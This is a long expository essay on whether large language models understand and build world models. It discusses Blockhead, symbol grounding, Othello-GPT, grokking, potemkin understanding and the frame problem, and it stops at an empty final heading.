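Block's example, which philosophers now call Blockhead, is a machine that works like LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, on an enormous scale. Its programmers list every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. One version imitates Block's aunt Bertha. Up to the length limit, it would converse as well as she does, but it does nothing except look things up.

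This argument distinguishes reliable ability from an internal model that explains the ability, and has little to do with consciousness. Like the Chinese Room, it stipulates perfect performance, so it limits what an observer can conclude from performance, not how well a machine can perform. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes even this limit, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

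Nobody could build the machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers a table that covers every string of 100 words, less than a minute of talk, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. It would need 10,000^100 entries, which is 10^400. The paper also proposes a measure of "intelligence density", which for a table is the logarithm of the number of entries divided by the table's size in bits:

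density = log₂(m)/(m × b)

Here m is the number of entries and b is the number of bits in each. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12, with 144 entries of 8 bits, has a density of about 0.006. As a table grows, its size increases much faster than the logarithm of the number of entries, so Blockhead's density is about 10^−400. Someone who judges intelligence by behaviour alone will reject this measure, which is designed to give tables low scores, but the number of entries is harder to dismiss.

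Most of those strings are gibberish, and Block's programmers would leave them out. The scaling formula roughly indicates how many would remain. Under the corrected constants, an ideal predictor has a loss of 1.82 per token, which is as uncertain as choosing among about six equally likely tokens (e^1.82 ≈ 6.2). That gives around 6.2^100, or 10^79, plausible passages of 100 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The original constants would give about 10^73. Chinchilla's parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 10^12 bits.

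A language model that converses sensibly on whatever people bring up therefore can't be storing all of its replies and has to compute many of them. When a system of limited size performs well over a wide range of subjects, that is fairly strong evidence that it contains something more compact than a table of replies, though Block is right that it isn't proof.

A model could store the answers to common questions and handle the rest with a patchwork of shallow rules. Success on new cases is the natural test, since a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12, the example in *Representation in large language models* (2025), has no answer for 13 × 12. But it is hard to be sure that a case is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers can also look for the structure inside the network.

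Block's machine also raises a problem for judging a system by the questions it asks. If the table contains a brilliant question, one of the programmers must have thought of it, and that person deserves the credit for judgement. A language model's training text likewise contains a great many questions that people thought worth asking. A good question from a model is therefore better evidence of the model's own judgement if nobody had written it down before.

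### The dictionary and the octopus

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad treated connection with the world as central to understanding. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches anything the words are about.

Harnad proposed tying a basic set of words to the ability to recognise things through the senses, and building further words from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognise the first zebra they see. He later added that even a robot with symbols grounded in this way might lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. In his view, grounding is necessary for full understanding but may not be enough.

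Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in their 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU". They argued that a system that learns only from form has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language.

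"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, though it has never seen the things they write about. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. This works for small talk. When she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can send back the sort of praise that followed earlier inventions, and she will read sense into it. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks she has. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and she discovers that it can't help her.

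With the bear example, Bender and Koller predict a failure of ability as well as a lack of understanding. Harnad made a similar prediction when he doubted that a machine could pass an unrestricted conversation test without drawing on sensory and motor skills. On this point the evidence favours scaling, since present-day chatbots give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks, and to far harder ones. In fairness to Bender and Koller, their octopus had heard only two people talking, while developers train models on the writing of millions, many of whom have described bears. The octopus may have failed because it lacked text about bears rather than contact with the world.

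Some gaps in ability seem to come from learning through text. In one psychological test, described by Keller and Eisenmann, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the person tested must say what the character believes is inside. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could pass the usual version, but when a researcher made the bag transparent, it often failed to consider that the character could see the popcorn. Later work traced many such errors to physical facts the model had not inferred, and stating those facts fixed many of the errors. People seldom write down that they can see into a transparent bag. But if an extra sentence can fill the gap, the model lacked information, which more text or pictures could supply.

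### Where a model's words could get their meaning

One reply to the octopus argument is that meaning doesn't have to come from outside language. Linguists have long observed that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and language models use this pattern when they represent each word as a list of numbers. According to "conceptual role" theories, one of which Block himself defended, much of a word's meaning lies in the inferences that connect it to other words. Someone who knows that a mortgage is a loan, that a house secures it and that missing payments can cost the borrower the house knows most of what "mortgage" means, even if they have never encountered one. The theory is even more plausible for words such as "prime number" or "electron", which scientists learn largely through their relations to other terms.

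*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) tries to make the question manageable by asking only about the meanings of words and sentences, using the theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. Relations among words could plausibly capture a good deal about sense. Reference is harder to capture, because those relations don't seem to connect the words to the planet itself.

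This is Searle's point about chess moves again, but here the size of the web makes some difference. A short run of symbols might stand for almost anything, but to read millions of pages about restaurants as chess games, someone would have to keep inventing arbitrary rules. That is logically possible, so relations alone may never fix what a word refers to, but they can leave very few natural candidates.

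Reference could also come through other people. Hilary Putnam argued that meaning depends partly on causal connections with the world, so a brain kept in a vat all its life could not refer to vats. He also noted that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when they say "elm", because others in their community can tell the difference. Putnam's ant had no connection with Churchill, but developers train language models on text by people who met him, voted for him or read about him. In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?", Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue on such grounds that a model's words may refer much as an ordinary speaker's do.

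Sceptics can reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. A parrot that picks up "elm" has a causal link to speakers of English, but few people would say that it talks about trees. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the claim in its title. Even if that claim is correct, a reader can give an output meaning and learn something true from it.

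The third possible source is contact with things. The octopus and the learner with the Chinese dictionary have only symbols to learn from, which is no longer true of the leading models. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "LLM" for systems that may process images and commands to software tools as well as text, and defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adjust. When such a system writes a program, runs it and sees it crash, the result depends on what the computer did and not just on which words usually follow which. If Harnad was right about what grounding is, these systems have some of it, though much less than a child has.

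Researchers disagree about whether post-training contributes to this. Schüle thinks it mainly controls a model's output and leaves its representation of language largely unchanged, but notes that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take the opposite view. Their view has some appeal, because rewarding true answers ties a model's words to how things are, whereas rewarding likely continuations ties them only to what people write. None of this would have persuaded Searle. A model receives an image as numbers, much as the man in his robot received the camera's signals as symbols, and Searle would have considered the numbers more meaningless symbols.

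The arguments in principle have not produced agreement. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) critically examines arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have mental states, and in 2026 Keller and Eisenmann rejected one of the most popular. It holds that a model trained only to predict the next token must be repeating memorised patterns, because its goal is so simple. They reply that this argument rests on misconceptions about how optimisation works. A simple goal can require complicated means, and we can't infer which means a model found from what its training rewarded. Block likewise insisted in 1981 that anyone who wants to know whether a system is intelligent has to find out how it produces its answers.

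## Whether learning to predict builds a model of the world

People often associate Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the argument that learning to predict text should lead to understanding. Text describes events that happened elsewhere, such as on a chessboard, in a laboratory or in someone's head, and those events affect which words come next. Someone who has read the first thirty moves of a chess game can guess a typical next move from habit, but to guess well they need to know where the pieces are. So as a network's loss falls, it should come to represent more of whatever produced its training text.

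This is surely right in part, because no model could store a table like Block's, so it has to work out its predictions from something more compact. But what it uses needn't resemble what produced the text. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The two methods give almost the same answer for the position of Mars next month, so training that rewards only correct positions needn't favour Newton's, even though only his also works for falling stones and tides.

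A falling loss shows only that a network contains some structure that predicts well. Researchers have to look inside the network or test it on a new task to find out what that structure is.

### A network that tracks a board it never saw

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz describe it in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. In 2023 a team led by Kenneth Li trained Othello-GPT, a network based on the early OpenAI model GPT-2, on written records of Othello games. Each record listed only the squares played, such as E3, D3, C5. The training data did not include the board or the rules.

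Othello is a hard test because the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can recolour discs in several directions at once. Othello-GPT still produced legal moves almost every time. Li's team had kept games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data, and the model almost always produced legal moves in those too.

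Li's team then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict some fact from the network's internal numbers alone, here whether a given square is empty, black or white. Probes that could only take weighted sums of the numbers did badly, but more flexible probes brought the error down to 1.7 per cent.

A sceptic can object that a flexible enough program might find almost anything. As Beckmann and Queloz put it, someone with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in the workings of a climate model, but nobody thinks the climate model understands jet streams. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered this objection by testing whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. With this change, they could read every square almost perfectly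 using simple weighted sums. The network had apparently organised the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

Both teams also edited the numbers that represent the board inside the network. Li's team changed a disc from black to white, and Nanda's team erased one. Othello-GPT then produced moves that were legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one. This is much better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the network uses its internal board to choose moves, which is what people usually mean by having a world model.

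The moves the network had to predict affected how much of the game it modelled. Li's team trained one version on random legal games and another on games between expert players, then measured which squares most affected each version's preferred move. In the first version, only the squares that made the move legal mattered much. In the second, distant squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network had learned some of the experts' strategy. Yuan and Søgaard later found similar internal representations of the board in larger, more recent language models.

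Still, Othello is a closed world with 64 squares, each in one of three states. Even there, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game. Nanda's team suspected that when only a few squares are empty, simple rules of thumb take less computation than tracking the whole board.

### Memorising first and finding the rule later

Discovering a general rule is different from tracking a situation. The clearest case of such a discovery is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a limit, or modulus, of 113, sums wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The team gave the network some of them, but never the rule.

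The model soon memorised all the training examples but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By examining the network's weights, Nanda's team worked out what it had learned. It turns each number into an angle, with 113 steps making a full circle, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means adding two rotations, which the network does with rules from school trigonometry such as

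cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network never has to subtract 113, because a rotation past the top of the circle simply carries on round. It then gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five values of k, each of which makes the angle turn k times as fast. For the right answer, every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. A single value of k would be too imprecise, because some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. With k = 20, for example, the same answer scores only 0.44, but an answer that is wrong by 17 scores 0.998. Adding the cosines picks out the right answer because it is the only one with a cosine of 1 for all five values of k.

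The team also switched off parts of the network at several points in training, to see how well it did with only the rotation procedure or only its memorised answers. The procedure had formed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights and so favours simpler solutions, caused the network to lose them. The team's models grokked only when training included this kind of pressure.

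This supports part of the argument from prediction, since the network did learn a rule that covers every case. But it already got every training example right before it relied on that rule, and it dropped the memorised answers because of the penalty on large weights. Language models may face a similar pressure because they train on far too much text to memorise all of it. That makes compact rules more likely, but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them for any particular subject.

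### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz fit these experiments into their three grades of internal model: concepts, facts and principles. Their main example of a concept is a pattern of internal activity that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures, and it reached its peak only for that bridge. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

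Some facts are fixed, such as Marie Curie being a physicist, which a model stores in its weights as a link between two concepts. Other facts change as the model works, and Beckmann and Queloz include the state of Othello-GPT's board among these. They class the procedure for modular addition as a principle, but not the induction head, a simpler mechanism that completes "Harry" with "Potter" if the two words appeared together earlier in the text. An induction head works for any pair of words, but it doesn't explain how any facts are connected.

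These grades describe mechanisms, and a single model contains many of them. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that estimates the total at about 92 and others that work out its final digits. Combining the results gives 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

Researchers found a mechanism in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. A model can therefore misjudge an argument even though it has the means to judge it correctly. For example, it is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if one of the premises is that all vegetations are institutions. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can also notice it and override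 their first reaction. They also argue that people look for simpler explanations that cover more facts, a drive they think language models lack.

Merullo and colleagues tried to separate the better mechanisms from the worse by looking for weights that matter to the loss on many inputs and weights that matter on only a few. When they removed the second group, the model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived. So some of a model's abilities rest on structure that it reuses across tasks, though we can't tell from a single answer whether the model used that structure.

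### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions well has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position, using 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999).

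A world model should make it possible to answer new questions with little data, as Newton's laws do for a physicist studying planets. To test the network for such a model, Vafa's team next trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on the planets in our solar system, giving it 1 per cent of the true values. Its predictions for the rest were poor. A very simple program did well with the same 1 per cent when it also had the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

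The team then trained the network on forces from a much larger set of simulated solar systems, and used a program to find the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three left out distance. When a model worked from the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

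The search program always returns some formula, even for outputs that follow no simple rule, so its results don't show that the network learned five strange theories of gravity. Vafa and colleagues conclude only that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, and they think it learned a collection of local rules of thumb.

They found something similar in Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks briefly on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, while one with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71. The trained network was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. In a separate test, the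 team trained a network to write out the board. Many of its boards were wrong but often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, so the network had recovered enough of the board to do what its training rewarded.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on Othello-GPT. A network can represent the board and use it to choose legal moves, yet not use it when retrained on an unrelated task with 100 examples. Brief retraining may show only what a network learns most easily, but that matters in practice. Networks that did better on these measures also did better on new tasks that depend on the board, such as identifying which player has more discs.

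In a more everyday case that Vafa described to Harvard, he and his colleagues trained a network on street directions in Manhattan, and it gave accurate routes 99 per cent of the time. When they tried to draw the map those routes implied, the result contained nonexistent roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonal streets through the grid.

### Why the network missed Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) traced part of the failure with the planets to the way Vafa's team had turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of random starting numbers, so nothing in those numbers showed that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, the network represented positions only roughly. The best simple read-out of a coordinate had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as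 four blurred clumps. A network can't work out a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately.

Liu's team gave their own networks the coordinates directly. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training fixed this, and the networks then predicted orbits better than ones that used tokens. But they still didn't reliably learn Newton's law. A network given the last 100 positions learned the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). A network given only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse only roughly.

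So a transformer can find something like Newton's law, and the original failure wasn't due to a limit of transformers in general. But the network that had found Kepler's ellipses made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. This counts against the claim that a lower loss brings a network closer to whatever produced its data, at least if that means the underlying cause. The ellipses are still real, and a network that represents them has a world model of a kind, but not one that would help it predict how a stone falls.

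Liu and colleagues describe their restriction to recent positions as a minimal assumption. It is a general one, but they chose two positions because they already knew Newton's physics, in which an object's position and velocity determine what it does next. Two successive positions are enough to give both. A scientist who didn't know the law would have had no obvious reason to choose the less accurate network. The team also had to know about force to look for it, and the network never produced an equation.

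### Correct definitions and wrong uses

These networks were trained only on moves, routes or orbits. Commercial language models were also trained on textbooks, and any of the leading ones can state Newton's law, so the question is whether they can use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) began by explaining why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that a person is likely to have.

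That reasoning fails if a machine can misunderstand in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call such cases "potemkins", after the fake villages whose painted fronts supposedly hid poverty. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme and, when asked, correctly said that its words didn't rhyme.

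Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write its own example and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table gives the share of these tasks that each model got wrong.

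| Model | Judging examples | Writing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The models were wrong on just over a quarter of the examples they judged, which is a lot for models that had just given the right definition. The published overall rate is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for this task so that random guessing would score 1.

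The test has some weaknesses. It assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) and still miss it in a real story. For the psychology questions, the models had to find biases in posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Identifying these biases is partly a matter of opinion, even for the experts who supplied the answers. Some of the poetry tasks may also be harder for a system that reads tokens than for a person who hears syllables. These weaknesses don't explain why a model would define a term in game theory and then build a wrong example of it.

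A correct definition was poor evidence that these models could apply the concept, whatever the right human comparison is. This also affects judgement about what to ask, since a model might define a controlled experiment correctly and still propose one that can't distinguish between two explanations.

### Whether the gaps shrink as models grow

For the planets, more data helped up to a point. In small-scale tests, Liu's team measured how far a network's sense of position fell short of a perfect R² of 1. The shortfall followed a scaling law:

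1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

Here D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the data cut the shortfall by a little over half, while doubling the number of bins made it about two and a half times as large. With 7,000 bins, the gains slowed markedly as the data grew towards 100 million tokens. Representing each token with 768 numbers instead of 32 helped little and may have hurt. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped dramatically. In this case at least, representing the problem better helped far more than scale did.

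These networks, including the ones that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026, were small and built for one purpose, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to a model thousands of times larger that was trained on text about physics. They do test whether a network can find a law it was never given. That is difficult to study in large language models, because a model that applies Newton's law correctly may have learned it from a textbook.

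The evidence on definitions is even less direct. Mancoridis and colleagues compared products from different companies rather than one design at several sizes. The models were all released in 2024 or early 2025, so the results can't show whether the problem has shrunk since. The two DeepSeek models allow a limited comparison because they differ mainly in reinforcement learning. R1 made slightly fewer mistakes when judging examples, but the difference is within the margin of error. It did no better at writing examples and worse at editing them. The training that made R1 much better at long calculations apparently didn't help it use concepts it could define.

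Size did help on tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. Keller and Eisenmann describe a set of questions that researchers wrote from scratch so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. Larger models did better than smaller ones, though GPT-4 still scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. These results are from 2024, and several generations of models have been released since.

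The biggest recent change concerns finding new rules. The procedure for modular addition stops changing when training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding "crystallised" and contrast it with "fluid" understanding, the ability to discover a new principle on the spot. The standard test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that this is usually harder for language models than for people.

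That is no longer true of the original puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

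Such a fast rise makes it hard to argue that these systems can only reuse rules from their training. But the scores don't separate the effects of scale from those of better methods, and they measure ability rather than what is inside the model. A system can solve a grid puzzle using a rule the puzzle's designer never intended, if both rules produce the same final grid.

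## How a system picks out what is relevant

When asked how long a stone would take to fall, the physicist wanted to know how high up it was. She knew thousands of other things about stones, buildings and the weather, but she didn't first check whether each one mattered. Asking a good question requires this kind of selection, because the asker has to choose one gap in their knowledge to fill and ignore countless others. Having a world model isn't enough to make that selection. The models that defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it presumably had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it.

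AI researchers met this difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to write common sense down as logic. They called it the frame problem.

### Writing down what doesn't change

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose a plan by proving, from a list of facts, that the plan would work. In one example, a person looks up another person's number in the phone book and dials it, and the program has to prove that the two end up in conversation. The proof failed at first because nothing on the list ruled out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a statement that the caller still has a telephone afterwards.

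The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules prove that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule specifies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. The obvious repair is to add "frame axioms", each stating that one action leaves one property unchanged. But M actions and N properties need almost M × N of these, so a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

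A better repair would be one general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this rule, because the rule has endless exceptions (moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour) and because in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Logicians later built systems in which new facts can cancel old conclusions, and the narrow problem is now more or less solved.

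### The robot, the battery and the bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the name for a much wider problem, which he introduced with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring out the bomb.

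Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next model, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to the list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

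R2D1 fails because it has to consider each fact to label it irrelevant, and considering them all takes too long. Dennett concluded that an intelligent system must be one that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and that it can't choose what to ignore by considering every fact.

Better knowledge wouldn't have saved the robots. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 perfect probabilities for everything its action might bring about. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the last of these matters, and R1D1 can't tell that from the probabilities. This is a problem for the view that judgement will follow from a falling loss, because a lower loss means better probabilities and R1D1's were already perfect.

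A rule to ignore whatever nobody has mentioned would be quick, and it is often right. McCarthy illustrated this with the old puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. Someone who suggests walking to a bridge upstream, because nobody said there wasn't one, has missed the point of the puzzle. But at a real river, a bridge might be the first thing to ask about.

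Not everyone agrees that Dennett's problem should be called the frame problem. McCarthy kept to the narrow meaning in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), and Lormand, in *Frame Problem* (1998), calls the wider objections to computational theories of mind "merely superficially related" to it. They have a point, since solving the logical problem did not help R2D1. But the wider problem is the one that matters for judgement about what to ask.

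### Fodor and Dreyfus

Jerry Fodor thought the wider problem was a basic obstacle to explaining thought as computation. Which results of an action are relevant depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it can then fill the cup, which matters for making tea, and it has left a patch of shelf bare, which matters for cleaning the cupboard. Fodor argued that nobody can set a limit in advance on which facts might bear on a belief, and he compared this with science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere. For example, the fact that heavy and light bodies fall alike turned out to bear on the geometry of space. The programs of his day applied rules to a few sentences at a time, and such rules can't take account of relevance when it depends on everything the system believes.

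One objection is that computers can search everything very quickly. A search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the mystery is how a system could work out that they were worth looking up.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for decades, argued that rules for relevance lead to a regress. A program needs the context to pick out the relevant facts, but it can identify the context only by its relevant features, and picking those out takes a wider context. On his view, people escape the regress because they are already involved in the situation, with bodies, skills and a long familiarity with how things behave, rather than starting from neutral facts. Some things therefore stand out to them without any rule.

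Fodor's argument implies that classical machines will do well where their designers can fix the relevant facts in advance, as in chess, and badly at open-ended reasoning. They should be especially bad at analogy, which connects fields that nobody thought were related. Dreyfus expected much the same. He was also dissatisfied with robots that didn't use stored descriptions, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. He saw more promise in models of the brain in which past experience shapes how the system responds without being stored as rules.

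These arguments have held up well as criticism of the programs they were aimed at. They are harder to apply to a language model. A kind of past experience has shaped its responses and nobody wrote its rules, but it has no body and its experience is mostly text.

### How attention weighs words

Attention is the mechanism in a transformer that handles relevance most directly. Suppose each word in the sentence "The robot pulled the wagon because the battery was on it" is one token. At the word "it", the network has to add information from earlier in the sentence to that word's list of numbers.

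The network first multiplies each word's list by three tables of weights, which gives three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, the query for "it" encodes what kind of information would help to interpret the word, the key for "wagon" encodes what kind "wagon" can provide, and the value holds the information itself. The network then scores each word by how well its key matches the query:

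score = (q · k)/√d

Here q · k means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. The network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1. With invented scores, the calculation might come out like this:

| Word | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| wagon | 4 | 54.6 | 0.75 |
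| battery | 2 | 7.4 | 0.10 |
| robot | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| each of the other eight | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

Finally, the network averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the list for "it", which now mostly carries information about the wagon. The network does this many times in parallel with different tables, and repeats the process in every layer. Grindrod, in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2026), argues that this mechanism amounts to a new theory of how context affects what words mean.

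Nobody specifies that wagons matter to this pronoun. Training adjusts the network's tables to lower the loss. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes mentioned a distantly related approach, which had had little success by then. They noted that one might get intelligence without understanding it by letting programs evolve in a demanding environment.

The network computes a score for every earlier word, which makes about 500,000 scores per set of tables for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Modern chips do this exhaustive check quickly, but it covers only the prompt. What the network learned in training is stored in its weights, and it doesn't go through those facts one by one. It can't get stuck outside the room like R2D1, because it produces a token after the last layer whether or not it has found the fact that matters. Fodor likened the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. The fixed number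 of layers solves that problem for each token, but a reasoning model that can write thousands of tokens before it answers still has the problem of when to stop.

### Solved, avoided or copied

Attention arguably solves the problem as Fodor posed it. He objected to rules that work on a few sentences at a time, whereas in a transformer any word in the prompt can affect any later one. The attention scores also depend on lists of numbers that the rest of the text has already shaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that much of the problem's importance comes from the assumption that thinking means computing over sentence-like representations, although some philosophers argue that the problem arises for neural networks too.

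Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether 13 models could pick out relevant facts. Oka told each model to act as a city guide, gave it ten facts, such as a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building about to collapse, and asked which affected the route to the library. Several commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored consistently high. This is weak evidence, because Oka used only one prompt, with five tries per model. Oka also listed the candidate facts and told the models that some could be ignored, which removed most of the frame problem.

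The same complaint applies to prompts in general. A person who writes a prompt has usually decided already what is worth mentioning, so the user may have solved the problem of relevance for the model.

A system may also pick out what is relevant by copying people. A network trained on human writing learns what people treat as relevant, which is usually a good guide. But a school maths problem normally contains the numbers needed to solve it and few others, so a network could learn to use every number it sees. People also leave out what everyone knows, which is probably why a model overlooked that one can see into a transparent bag of popcorn. Children learn what matters from adults too, so copying is a fault only where the usual patterns of writing mislead. Researchers can create such cases by adding an irrelevant detail or leaving out a relevant one.

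### Adding an irrelevant detail

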